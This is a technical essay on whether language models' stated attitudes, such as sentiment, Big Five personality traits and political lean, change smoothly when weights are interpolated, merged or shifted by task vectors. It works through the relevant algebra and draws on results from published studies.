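# Do a Language Model's Attitudes Change Smoothly in Weight Space? Evidence from Interpolation, Merging and Task Vectors

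## Attitudes, weight paths and what "smooth" means

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. Two models with the same architecture have the same list of weights but with different values, so a researcher can average the two lists entry by entry, or subtract one from the other, and run the result as a model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, trace the practice to 2018, when researchers mostly averaged successive states of a single training run. It has since become a standard way to combine models, because it needs no further training and the result takes no more compute to run than any one of the original models.

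Most of this work concerns skills such as classifying images or solving mathematics problems. But models also differ in the personalities and opinions they express, such as how gregarious they sound or whether they favour lower or higher taxes. Averaging the weights of two such models produces a third, whose views nobody trained directly. It might hold a view midway between the two, side wholly with one of them, or talk nonsense. The question here is which of these happens, and whether a model's attitudes change smoothly as its weights move from one setting to another.

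### Moving through weight space

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller and more specific body of text. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in its training. Write θ₀ for the checkpoint before fine-tuning and θ_ft for the one after. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named the difference between them a task vector:

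τ = θ_ft − θ₀

They then added multiples of it back to the starting model:

θ₀ + ατ

The coefficient α sets how much of the change to add. At 0 the model stays as it was, at 1 it becomes the fine-tuned model, and at 0.5 its weights are halfway between the two. Values above 1 move the weights past those of the fine-tuned model. Negative values subtract the change, which researchers call negation.

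A linear path is the set of all weighted averages of two models:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B

If θ_A is the starting model and θ_B its fine-tuned version, the two formulas describe the same line. Extrapolation continues that line past either model, so negation is a form of extrapolation.

Suppose a path runs between two fine-tuned copies of a model, one trained on left-wing essays and the other on right-wing essays. Each copy's task vector contains a political part and a shared component that comes from the training recipe and the essay format. In the ideal case, the political parts are exact opposites and cancel at the midpoint, but the shared component stays at full strength because it is the same in both vectors. The midpoint therefore differs from the original, politically neutral model because it keeps a habit of writing essays.

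An average of more than two models is usually called a soup. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) defines a uniform soup as the plain average of several models fine-tuned from one starting point. A greedy soup adds models one at a time and keeps each only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall. The paper tested both on 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. On the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark, the uniform soup scored 79.97 per cent, only 0.41 points below the best single version at 80.38, and the greedy soup scored 81.03. The greedy method needs a measure of accuracy, which does not exist for an opinion about taxation, so the uniform soup is more natural for studying attitudes.

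A merge combines several models' weights into one model, and the simplest kind is a soup, which averages them. Two popular methods, TIES and DARE, also change the task vectors. TIES zeroes the small entries of each task vector and keeps only changes that agree in sign, while DARE deletes entries at random and scales up the rest. Models made with either method generally lie off the straight line, so results from them may not apply to models on it.

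Song and Zheng also give the standard explanation of why averaging can fail, which is that the linear path between two models may cross a barrier, a stretch where the model performs worse than at both ends. Barriers are usually low or absent between models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint (a property called linear mode connectivity) and often high between models trained separately.

### What counts as a stated attitude

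Psychologists sometimes distinguish an attitude, a durable orientation towards something, from an opinion, its visible expression. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, treat the two as synonyms. They define an attitude as requiring an object, an evaluation of it, and an agent that makes the evaluation, in this case the language model. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, also uses "attitude" for both.

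A stated attitude is what a model says it favours, feels or is like. With this more modest term, we don't have to decide whether a model is an agent with orientations of any kind. Stated attitudes include sentiment, toxicity, self-reported personality, and political and moral opinions. Three kinds of instrument convert these statements into numbers.

The oldest way to measure a model's attitudes is with a questionnaire. Researchers give the model survey items and either read its written answer or compare the probabilities it assigns to answer options such as "A" and "B". For political opinion, they often use political scientists' surveys or the Political Compass, a popular two-axis test. Personality questionnaires usually follow the Big Five framework, which describes people by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

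A text classifier can measure a model's attitudes without relying on self-report. The model writes freely, and the classifier, a separate, smaller program, labels the text. Ilharco and colleagues measured toxicity this way, running a classifier called Detoxify on a thousand texts from each version of GPT-2, an early language model.

The third method uses another large model as a judge. *PoliTune* (2024), a study of political fine-tuning, had GPT-4 rate each response from 0 (very left-leaning) to 20 (very right-leaning), and also gave the fine-tuned models the Political Compass test.

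Researchers often mix these methods. *Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) interviews models with a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and uses a GPT model to convert their conversational replies into scores from 1 to 5. It also asks each model to describe itself in 300 words and counts features of the vocabulary. Any such number depends on both the model and the instrument, and the choice of instrument can change the shape of a curve.

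Direct evidence is lacking for political opinion. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes fine-tuning the same version of GPT-3.5 into a LeftWingGPT and a RightWingGPT. The left-wing model's training text consisted of 34,434 snippets from left-leaning magazines, books and synthetic answers. The right-wing model moved right on four political orientation tests. The two models would be ideal endpoints for a linear path, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not release the weights, so outside researchers cannot average them.

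*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) likewise scores political lean before and after fine-tuning. In one of its odder checks, models chose between literal directions: left or right, port or starboard, clockwise or anticlockwise. The original model took the right-coded option 47 per cent of the time, the right-trained models 54 to 55 per cent, and the left-trained ones 39 to 42. The original model falls between the two groups, as we would expect if attitudes changed smoothly, but these models are all endpoints. No published study seems to score political or moral opinions at intermediate points along a weight path, although many open-weight models would allow it.

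### Why continuity settles almost nothing

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that the final internal representation of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, is a real-analytic function of its weights. The representation is therefore smooth in the literal, mathematical sense. Real-analytic is a strong form of smooth, meaning that the function has derivatives of every order and equals its Taylor series near each point. The proof relies on each operation in the network (matrix products, exponentials, normalisation, a suitable activation function) being analytic, since a finite chain of analytic operations is also analytic.

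One more matrix product and exponential formula turn that representation into token probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is a product of token probabilities. So the probability that a model answers "agree" to a survey item changes continuously with the weights, as does any score that averages over possible answers, which means that a small enough step in weight space always makes a small change in the attitude.

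Nikolaou and colleagues mention that activation functions with a kink break analyticity, as does quantization, which rounds numbers to a coarse grid. Of the two, only quantization can also break continuity. A score that records only the most probable answer can also jump when "disagree" overtakes "agree", even though the underlying probabilities change gradually.

None of this says how small "small enough" is. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) derives ceilings on how fast a transformer's outputs can change with its parameters. For an attention layer, the ceiling on the change in output, per unit of the largest change in any single weight, is

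3HA³BN³

where H is the number of attention heads, N the width of the layer, A a limit on the size of the inputs and B a limit on the size of the weights. Take 32 heads and a width of 4,096, ordinary figures for a mid-sized model, and set both limits to 1. The ceiling comes to about 6.6 trillion. It is a worst case, and real layers presumably stay far below it, but a guarantee this loose permits behaviour that any practical person would call a sudden switch.

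Something close to a switch appears in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026), which interpolates linearly between pairs of models in which one answers directly and the other reasons at length first. The paper reports a smooth, monotone trade-off between accuracy and length as the coefficient rises to 0.9. It also reports how often the interpolated model entered its thinking mode on five sets of mathematics problems.

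| Coefficient (0 = direct, 1 = thinking) | Qwen3-4B pair: accuracy, % | Qwen3-4B pair: thinking mode, % | Qwen2.5-Math-7B pair: accuracy, % | Qwen2.5-Math-7B pair: thinking mode, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 | 0 | 34.6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 81.0 | 0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 85.3 | 64 | 57.6 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 89.9 | 100 | 66.2 | 79 |
| 1 | 88.2 | 100 | 67.3 | 100 |

For the Qwen3-4B pair, accuracy climbs by a few points at each step up to 0.7, while thinking mode goes from absent at 0.3 to universal at 0.7, within the middle two-fifths of the path. Both measures come from the same models, and both are continuous. The steep part also varies with the question. The midpoint model used thinking mode on 83 per cent of a set of school arithmetic problems but only half of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. A reasoning mode is not an attitude, but these results show that "the model changes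 smoothly along the path" can be true of one measurement and badly misleading about another from the same run.

### Four tests

A better question than continuity is how far straight-line behaviour persists. Let s(α) be the attitude score of the model θ₀ + ατ; the plot of s against α is the response curve. Since the underlying function is analytic, a Taylor expansion holds near zero:

s(α) = s(0) + bα + ½kα² + …

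Here b is the slope of the score in the direction of the task vector, and k is its curvature in that direction. When α is very small, the slope term dominates and the attitude behaves like a direction in weight space. But fine-tuned models are at α = 1, which is not necessarily small enough for the slope term to dominate.

Song and Zheng quote a bound under which the loss (training error) of the model midway between two others exceeds the average of their losses by at most L/8 times the squared distance between the two models, where L limits the curvature of the loss. The same algebra applies to an attitude score with limited curvature, so doubling the distance between the two models quadruples the amount by which the bound allows the midpoint score to exceed the average.

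Four tests make the question concrete, and they closely match the four experiments of Sun and colleagues. Sun and colleagues built ten personality vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, with a high and a low version for each Big Five trait.

**Is the response curve gradual and monotone?** A curve is monotone if the score never reverses direction as α rises, and gradual if no short stretch of the path contains most of the change. A curve can have only one of these properties, as a step (monotone) and a gentle hump (gradual) do.

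Sun and colleagues scored each vector at twenty values of the coefficient α, from 0.1 to 2.0, and found correlations above 0.9 between α and trait score. A high correlation is a weak test of whether the score changes gradually. A curve that is flat for the first two-fifths of its range, rises only in the middle fifth, and then stays flat has a correlation with α of about 0.92. The plotted points are therefore better evidence of gradual change than the correlation is.

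**Does subtraction mirror addition?** Exact mirroring means

s(−α) − s(0) = −[s(α) − s(0)]

so that subtracting a vector lowers the score by as much as adding it raises it. A weaker version asks only that the two moves go in opposite directions, as when Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a toxicity vector from GPT-2 and got less toxic text.

The first test does not imply the second. With b = k = 1 in the expansion above and later terms ignored, adding the vector raises the score by 1.5, while subtracting it lowers the score by only 0.5, even though the curve has no jumps or reversals between 0 and 1.

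Bounded scales also make reversal harder to measure. On the five-point questionnaire, Llama's openness started at 4.24, and fine-tuning for low openness cut it to 2.06. An equal rise would take the score to 6.42, above the maximum of 5. Studies of reversal have to account for how close the starting model's score was to the end of the scale.

**Do several vectors add independently?** Suppose we add two vectors at once, θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂, and score the first attitude. The vectors are independent if this score depends only on α₁, so that increasing extraversion, for example, doesn't change agreeableness. Additivity is a looser requirement that allows the second vector to shift the first score, as long as the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects. If a "left-wing" vector also makes a model ruder, by the same amount regardless of which other vectors are added, its effect is additive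 but not independent.

Sun and colleagues merged five vectors at a time, in all 32 combinations of high and low. They kept each coefficient between 0.1 and 0.4 because the models followed instructions less well once the five coefficients summed to more than 2. Their combined models therefore cover a much smaller range along each direction than their single-trait models.

**Does a vector work on other checkpoints?** A vector τ computed from one model can be added to another of the same architecture, giving θ′ + ατ. If the attitude has a direction throughout weight space, and not only near the first model's weights, the score should move by roughly the same amount in both models. Sun and colleagues tried their vectors on role-playing, Korean and image-reading models, all built on the same Llama model. How different the second model can be before the vector stops working is a separate question,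 related to linear mode connectivity.

The first test moves forwards along a line in weight space, and the second moves backwards along it. The third covers the plane or higher-dimensional space that several vectors span, and the fourth uses a parallel line elsewhere. If the score were a linear function of the weights over the whole region, the response curve would be straight, reversal exact, effects additive and transfer perfect. Strict independence would also require that moving along the extraversion vector not change the agreeableness score. A claim that "personality is linear in weight space" usually rests on one or two of these tests.

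### Averaging the wrong thing

LoRA adapters, which many researchers train instead of whole models, can produce a bent response curve for a reason unrelated to attitudes.

A LoRA adapter stores the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, called factors:

ΔW = cBA

where c is a fixed scaling constant. The saving is large. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has nearly 17 million entries, while two factors of rank 8 have about 65,000 between them. (The letters A and B are the customary names for the factors and have no connection with the end models of a path.)

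Suppose one adapter teaches a model to sound optimistic and another teaches it to sound pessimistic. The linear path between the two models averages the updates:

c[(1 − α)B₁A₁ + αB₂A₂]

It is tempting to average the stored factors, since those are what the files contain. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, write out what happens when one does. Multiplying the averaged factors gives

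c[(1 − α)²B₁A₁ + α²B₂A₂ + α(1 − α)(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)]

Averaging the A and B factors separately gives each update a weight of one quarter at the midpoint, instead of the one half it has on the true linear path. The remaining weight goes to two cross terms that pair one adapter's B with the other's A, and training produced neither of them. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) objects that nothing guarantees one adapter's B will work with the output of another's A.

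Averaging two adapters' factors instead of their updates can be badly misleading, as an extreme case shows. Flipping the sign of both factors in an adapter leaves their product unchanged, because (−B)(−A) = BA, so two files can contain opposite numbers and define the same model. Averaging their updates gives that same model at every point on the path, so the response curve is flat. Averaging their factors scales the update by (2α − 1)², so the update and the fine-tuned attitude both vanish at the midpoint. A plot would then show a deep valley between two identical models. Real adapters rarely line up this way, and the two kinds of average coincide if both adapters share the same A matrix, but any distortion between these extremes is possible.

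The practical harm from the cross terms is less settled than the algebra. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that merging factors separately typically lowers average performance by over 10 per cent compared with merging the products, and attributes the loss to the cross terms. *Mostly Reading* (2026), which studies adapters trained on individual documents, points out that such comparisons are confounded, because averaging the factors of N adapters also shrinks each adapter's own update to 1/N² of its strength, whereas averaging the updates shrinks it to 1/N.

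Dividing each summed factor by √N separates the two effects, because it restores the weight of 1/N and keeps the cross terms. After this correction, the cross terms still lowered scores by about ten points on a set of eight vision tasks. They barely lowered scores on the document adapters, where most of the statistically clear differences favoured keeping them. The comparison is imperfect because the rival method had to compress its result. Even so, these results give little basis for predicting the size of a dip in advance or subtracting it afterwards.

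Zangooei and colleagues avoid this problem by adding each adapter's update to the base model first, then interpolating the resulting full weights. The only drawback is that an average of two rank-8 updates can have rank 16, so it may no longer fit in a file of the original size. *Latent Merger* (2026) includes a baseline that compresses the average back to the original rank by keeping its largest components, which moves it slightly off the line. Studies of attitudes seldom need this compression. Readers can't interpret a dip midway between two adapters as evidence about the attitude unless they know which average produced it.

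## The case that attitudes are smooth directions

The idea that an attitude is a direction in weight space starts from how little fine-tuning changes a model's weights. In *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022) trained GPT-2 Large to write favourable film reviews, using a thousand steps at a learning rate of one millionth. If they used Adam, the usual training algorithm, each step moved a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so hardly any weight can have moved by much more than a thousandth in total. Almost any smooth function is close to a straight line over such a short distance, and a score of the model's sentiment should be too.

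### The first-order argument

Let f(θ) be the attitude score as a function of the weights. Close to the starting model,

f(θ₀ + ατ) ≈ f(θ₀) + α ∇f(θ₀)·τ

Each entry of the gradient ∇f(θ₀) is the rate at which the score changes as the corresponding weight increases. The dot product multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the task vector and adds up the results, which gives the slope b of the response curve. If the approximation held everywhere, the score would be a linear function of the weights, which is the ideal case for all four tests.

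Rofin and colleagues apply this argument to sentiment. They take the approximation from lazy training, a theory that Chizat and colleagues introduced in 2018, which holds that a sufficiently wide network can learn a task with weight changes so small that its outputs remain nearly linear in the weights. With a task vector τ⁺ from positive reviews and another, τ⁻, from negative ones, the approximation becomes

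f(θ₀ + ατ⁺ + βτ⁻) ≈ f(θ₀) + αC⁺ + βC⁻

where C⁺ and C⁻ are the two slopes. Rofin and colleagues point out that interpolation would work even if these slopes varied from place to place, so long as C⁺ stayed positive and C⁻ stayed negative. This weaker condition guarantees that the score always moves the right way. It doesn't guarantee a straight line.

The argument needs a score that varies smoothly with the model's probabilities, and a slope that isn't close to zero. (Training on cookery might leave a model's view of taxation with almost no slope at all, and then curvature is all that remains.) Above all, it needs the gradient to stay roughly constant over the length of the task vector. The next term in the expansion is ½α²τᵀHτ, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the score, and τᵀHτ is the curvature k of the response curve. Its size relative to the first-order term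 is

α|k| / 2|b|

so it matters twice as much at α = 2 as at α = 1. Longer training has a similar effect. If it doubles the length of τ without turning it, b doubles and k quadruples, and the curve at α = 1 is twice as far from straight.

Small changes to individual weights don't guarantee that this ratio is small. Sun and colleagues derived their personality vectors from training about as light as the film-review models', with roughly 470 steps at a learning rate of at most five millionths. On the same assumption about Adam, each weight moved by at most about 0.002. Yet the low-agreeableness model scored 1.33 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.24 for the original. Training had moved about eight billion weights in whatever combination changed the text most, and the tiny changes added up. The first-order argument is therefore a reason to expect a straight line, but it doesn't prove there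 is one.

It is also surprisingly hard to see curvature between α = 0 and α = 1. Suppose the curvature takes away a quarter of what the slope would have gained by α = 1:

s(α) − s(0) = b(α − ¼α²)

Between α = 0 and α = 1, this curve differs from the straight line joining its ends by at most about 8 per cent of the rise over that range. Ordinary questionnaire noise could hide a difference that small, so a researcher who only interpolates could easily call the curve linear. But it stops rising at α = 2, and by α = 4 the whole effect has vanished.

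### Between two end models

The film-review experiment used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labelled sentences from reviews. Rofin and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 Large on the positive sentences and another on the negative ones, then built models along the straight line between their weights. Each model wrote 25 continuations of every prompt, each up to 30 tokens long. A classifier scored each continuation 0 if it was negative, 0.5 if neutral and 1 if positive. The average score rose smoothly from the negative model to the positive one.

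They also checked that the interpolated models still wrote fluently. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so fluent text usually has low perplexity. The generated text's perplexity, measured with the larger GPT-2 XL, stayed stable along the whole path, and so did its grammar scores from a separate classifier. Without these checks, the sentiment curve would be much weaker evidence of a smooth change, because a model that wrote gibberish at the midpoint might also get a middling sentiment score. A classifier is likely to label a text neutral when it detects no sentiment in it.

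Rofin and colleagues also measured sentiment without using a classifier. They gave the models the prompt "The movie was" and recorded the probabilities of possible next words. Favourable words became steadily more likely along the path, and unfavourable words became steadily less likely.

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, repeated the exercise on a newer model, Llama2-7b, with five attributes. For each attribute they trained two LoRA adapters, one for each extreme. They trained the simple-language adapter on TinyStories, a collection of easy children's stories, and the complex-language one on chapters of novels. For the other four pairs they used formal and informal answers to questions, polite and impolite documents, positive and negative reviews, and humorous and plain image captions. They averaged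 the adapters' full weight updates rather than their low-rank factors, so the resulting models lie on a straight line in weight space.

Each model then wrote three continuations of each of a thousand story prompts. For each attribute, a classifier gave the probability that the text had that attribute. All five scores rose smoothly between the end models. Politeness, formality and simplicity appeared to rise in straight lines, while sentiment and humour flattened out at one or both ends. This counts slightly against the view that attitudes are straight directions, because sentiment is the clearest attitude of the five, while formality and simplicity are ways of writing.

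The interpolated models stayed fluent in this study too, by a different measure. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis tested how well each one predicted text from Wikipedia, and every one did better than both end models or fell between them. Geometry may explain part of this. The task vectors were close to perpendicular in most cases. If two perpendicular vectors have the same length, their midpoint is only 71 per cent of that length from the original model, so it changes the model less than either end does. In a two-dimensional map of the weights, the interpolated models are also generally closer to the original than the end models are.

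The absence of a barrier extends beyond old models and small adapters. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) examined paths between base models and their post-trained variants, such as versions trained further to act as assistants, and found no sharp loss barriers. It found the same for smaller models trained to imitate them. The paper measured loss and accuracy, so its results are evidence about whether the models along a path still function, and only indirect evidence about their attitudes.

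### Rising is not the same as straight

The plateaus in sentiment and humour can plausibly be reconciled with smooth directions. The first-order argument applies most naturally to logits, the raw numbers that a network converts into probabilities, and the conversion is nonlinear. Suppose the log-odds that a text is positive rise in a straight line from −3 to 3 along a path. The probability is then 5, 18, 50, 82 and 95 per cent at five evenly spaced points from start to end. The probability curve flattens at both ends even though the log-odds rise at a constant rate. The scores in the Llama 2 experiment were probabilities of this kind.

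Training length is another possible cause of the flattening. The sentiment adapters trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and all the others for one, so the sentiment models may have reached the top and bottom of the scale well before the ends of the path. But the humour curve also flattened, even though its adapters trained for only one epoch.

The most detailed response curves come from the personality experiments by Sun and colleagues, who trained each vector on 10,000 dialogues. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, almost the entire scale, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 for a method that amplifies or suppresses individual neurons. Results on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were similar. A survey by Song and Zheng now lists the same procedure, scaling a task vector to adjust a capability continuously, as one of four standard operations.

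The correlations above 0.9 don't rule out bent curves, and the agreeableness scores suggest that at least one curve is bent. The low-agreeableness vector cut the score by 2.91 points, from 4.24 to 1.33, when it was added once. Adding it a second time can have cut the score by only about another 0.23, since no model scored below 1.1. If the score fell in a straight line to 1.33 at α = 1 and then slowly to 1.1 at α = 2, its correlation with α across the twenty coefficients that Sun and colleagues used would still be 0.91 in absolute value.

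The score may have leveled off because the scale stops at 1, so a score of 1.33 can barely fall any further. The low-agreeableness model's text supports this explanation. At α = 1, it wrote that it was interested only in people who could help it achieve its goal. At α = 2, it wrote "you're just a pawn in my game" and said it would discard the reader afterwards. These are single samples, but the hostility seems to have kept growing after the score had nearly stopped falling.

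A response curve can also bulge upwards in the middle. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) interpolated between two motion-generation models, one tuned to be adversarial and the other to be realistic. The interpolated models scored strictly above the straight line between the ends. The paper explains this by assuming that the rewards are strongly concave near the end models, meaning that they curve downwards by at least some amount m throughout that region. The reward at the midpoint must then exceed the average of the two ends by at least m/8 times the squared distance between them. This second-order effect is beneficial and large enough to see on a graph. The explanation may not apply to a sentiment score, however, because a reward that peaks near a trained model has to curve downwards there, and a sentiment score may have no peak nearby.

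The results were less favourable in *Fusian* (Chen and Pan, 2026), which applied the personality-vector method to Qwen3-14B as a baseline for its own method. For each of the eight poles of the Myers-Briggs typology, such as thinking and feeling, Chen and Pan requested a series of evenly spaced intensities and compared them with the intensities they obtained. The correlation between requested and obtained intensity was 0.62 overall, 0.84 for both thinking and feeling, 0.53 for extraversion and −0.15 for intuition.

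These numbers aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which correlated the score with the coefficient itself, but that difference can't explain the negative correlation for intuition. If the score rose smoothly with the coefficient, even badly calibrated coefficients would give a clearly positive correlation, as long as larger requests got larger coefficients. The trait or its questionnaire may be part of the problem, since several methods that never scale a vector also produced negative correlations for intuition. The scoring also ignores neutral answers, so when a model answers nearly every question neutrally, a change in one of its few other answers can change the percentage a lot.

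Chen and Pan conclude that the relation between weights and personality is non-linear, and their second piece of evidence comes from their own method. It saves adapters throughout a training run, then uses a small network to choose how much of each to mix for a requested intensity. When they replaced the learned mixture with straight-line interpolation between the two adapters whose scores were nearest the target, the average error doubled from 5 to 10 points out of 100. This is evidence against a straight-line relation but much weaker evidence against a smooth one, because the learned mixtures reached an overall correlation of 0.88, and no such method could work if the trait jumped unpredictably as the mixture changed. Even the plain personality vectors missed their targets by only 11 points on average, compared with 23 or 24 for prompts that told the same model to be, for example, 70 per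 cent extraverted.

### Past the end models

If sentiment is a direction, it should keep rising past α = 1, the point where training ended. Rofin and colleagues found that positive sentiment did rise beyond the positive model, while perplexity and grammar remained stable for some distance. Their explanation is that training minimised the error in predicting positive reviews, and the weights that predict such reviews best needn't be the weights that produce the most positive text. Near the end of training, the error is close to a minimum, but the sentiment score may still be rising.

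*OPDArena* (2026) scaled the weight changes of five models by coefficients from 0 to 2 and found a related pattern for accuracy. The best trade-off between learning the task and retaining other abilities came at a coefficient below 1 for models trained to imitate example answers, and above 1 for models trained by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The personality vectors and the sentiment models both came from imitation training, so α = 1 may already be somewhat too high for their general abilities, even if the attitude would keep strengthening at higher values.

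In the Llama 2 experiment, many of the scores continued their trend down to about α = −1 and up to about α = 2, but changed unpredictably beyond those points. The models' ability to predict Wikipedia text deteriorated sharply from about the same points. This looks more like a language model breaking down, leaving the classifier to rate damaged text, than like an attitude curving away from a straight line. *Continuous Language Model Interpolation Yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis, 2025), the journal version of the study, claims predictable behaviour only within the interpolation region.

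Sun and colleagues met no such trouble. Their models' scores on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, hardly changed for a single vector at any coefficient up to 2.0. The two results look contradictory until one compares the distances involved. On a path between two opposite models, α = 2 means

θ₀ + 2τ⁺ − τ⁻

If the two task vectors are perpendicular and equally long, this point is √5 (about 2.2) vector lengths from the original model. If they overlap, it is somewhat closer. The personality experiments stopped at 2 vector lengths, just short of where the Llama 2 models began to fail. The comparison is rough because the models and training differed, but a model that still works at α = 2.0 is no evidence about α = 3.

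The direction of movement in weight space matters as well as the distance. Rofin and colleagues built about 400 models on a grid, adding anywhere from −4 to 4 times each of their two vectors. Perplexity stayed low along a strip where the two coefficients were equal in size and opposite in sign. The component the vectors share, a habit of writing like a film reviewer, cancels out on that strip but not on the ordinary path between the end models. Rofin and colleagues warn against reading too much into the low perplexity, because GPT-2 XL naturally assigns lower perplexity to text in the style of GPT-2 than to film reviews.

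The safest way to change an attitude by a large amount is probably to train two opposite models with the same recipe and add the difference between their weights to the original model. Subtracting a single vector also removes whatever it shares with other vectors, which is why the subtracted personality vectors had mixed results.

### Away from the line

The evidence so far comes from moving along a line through the trained models. The first-order argument also yields predictions about models off that line, which are a stricter test of it.

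Since the gradient is supposed to be the same throughout the region, the score should have the same slope along any parallel line. Rofin and colleagues tested this by moving from the original GPT-2 in the direction from the negative model to the positive one. After they aligned the scales of the two coefficients, sentiment changed by a similar amount on both lines. However, the lines are close together, so this is an easy version of the test.

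Their comparison with ensembling is more telling. An ensemble runs several models side by side and combines their logits at every token. The version they used, DExperts, takes the original model's logits z⁰ and adds the difference between the positive and negative models' logits:

z = z⁰ + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

If logits were exactly linear in the weights, mixing the logits and mixing the weights would give the same probabilities, but otherwise there is no general reason for them to agree. For α between 0 and 1, the two methods produced almost identical curves for both sentiment and perplexity. Many kinds of function could produce a smooth response curve, but this agreement is what we would expect if the network were close to linear over the whole region. *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026) is a partial counterexample. It found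 that combining the outputs of separately trained adapters controlled attributes more effectively than averaging their weights, and a linear network would show no such gap at equal mixing strengths.

Moving a vector to a different checkpoint is a larger step still. Write θ′ = θ₀ + φ for a model that has had some other fine-tuning φ. To second order, the slope of the attitude score at the new model is

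b + φᵀHτ

so the vector should work as before if the other training φ barely changes the gradient along τ. It may fail if the two kinds of training interact. Nothing in the response curve of the original model reveals the size of this cross term, which makes transfer a separate piece of evidence.

Sun and colleagues report that their personality vectors transferred successfully to other versions of Llama. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to play characters such as Beethoven, and adding the high-extraversion vector raised his extraversion score from a rather low 2.4 to 3.9. When asked whether he was sometimes shy, the original Beethoven recalled an isolated childhood, while the modified one replied, "I am not shy. I am a master of my craft." The vectors came from English dialogues, but they also changed the answers of Korean and Chinese versions of Llama in the intended direction.

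| Model | Extraversion before | With high-extraversion vector | With low-extraversion vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 |
| Korean version | 3.15 | 4.44 | 3.00 |
| Chinese version | 2.25 | 3.75 | 2.13 |

The high vector transferred well, but the low vector hardly transferred at all. At a coefficient of 1, the low vector reduced the original model's score by 0.85 points. The Korean merge used a coefficient of 1.4, so its score would have fallen by about 1.2 points if the effect had scaled linearly, but it fell by only 0.15.

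Even that small drop is hard to attribute to the vector. For the Korean and role-playing models, Sun and colleagues didn't simply add a vector to the finished model. They also kept only 0.6 of the model's own fine-tuning:

θ₀ + 0.6φ + 1.4τ

which moves it 40 per cent of the way back towards the original Llama. On a straight-line reckoning, that retreat alone would take the Korean model's extraversion from 3.15 to about 3.01, almost exactly where it ended up with the low vector. (The reckoning is approximate, since the Korean model answered a Korean version of the questionnaire.) For Beethoven, the retreat would explain less than 0.2 of the 1.5 points gained. So the evidence for transfer is good where the vector raised extraversion and weak where it lowered it.

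The last transfer was to a version of Llama that can read images. High-trait and low-trait models described how a photograph made them feel, and ten human annotators chose the more favourable response. People with known personalities had liked the photographs on Flickr. The annotators tended to choose the response from the model whose trait matched those people's, and the model's general understanding of images declined only slightly. The personality vector therefore affected responses to images, although its training dialogues contained none.

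Sun and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations. When prompted to adopt a personality, the original Llama had representations very similar to those of a model fine-tuned for it. On school arithmetic problems, fine-tuning for personality barely changed the representations. They infer that the original model could already represent the traits, and that the vectors mainly make the model express them. That would help explain why a small step in the weights is enough and why the same step works in related models, which presumably inherited the same representations.

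## The case that smoothness holds only between similar models

The models at the two ends of an attitude path are usually similar, because researchers train both from the same checkpoint, briefly, with the same recipe and on the same kind of text. A sceptic can therefore explain the smooth curves without supposing that attitudes are directions in weight space. On this view, attitudes change smoothly along a straight path when both end models work in the same way, because averaging two versions of one internal procedure gives a third version of it, while averaging two unrelated procedures may give something that does neither job. The smooth curves would then result from how researchers made the end models, and would be weak evidence of how a network stores an attitude.

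The idea comes from research on linear mode connectivity, and it depends on a particular way of measuring barriers.

### Measuring a barrier

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compare the loss at each point on a path with the weighted average of the losses at its ends:

barrier = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − (1 − α)L(θ_A) − αL(θ_B)]

Suppose a researcher measures the loss at five points:

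| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the path | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Weighted average of the ends | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Excess | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The barrier is 0.5, at α = 0.75. Some papers instead subtract the plain average of the two end losses, here 2.2, which would give a barrier of 0.6. *BUMP* (2026) defines the barrier this way, but only for models with roughly equal losses. This condition matters because the plain average would give a barrier of 0.2 even if the loss rose in a straight line from 2.0 to 2.4.

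Linear mode connectivity requires a loss barrier close to zero, which guarantees only that the loss stays low along the path. Yang and colleagues cite linear mode connectivity to justify interpolating between their direct and thinking models. Accuracy held up, but thinking mode still switched on within a short stretch of the path.

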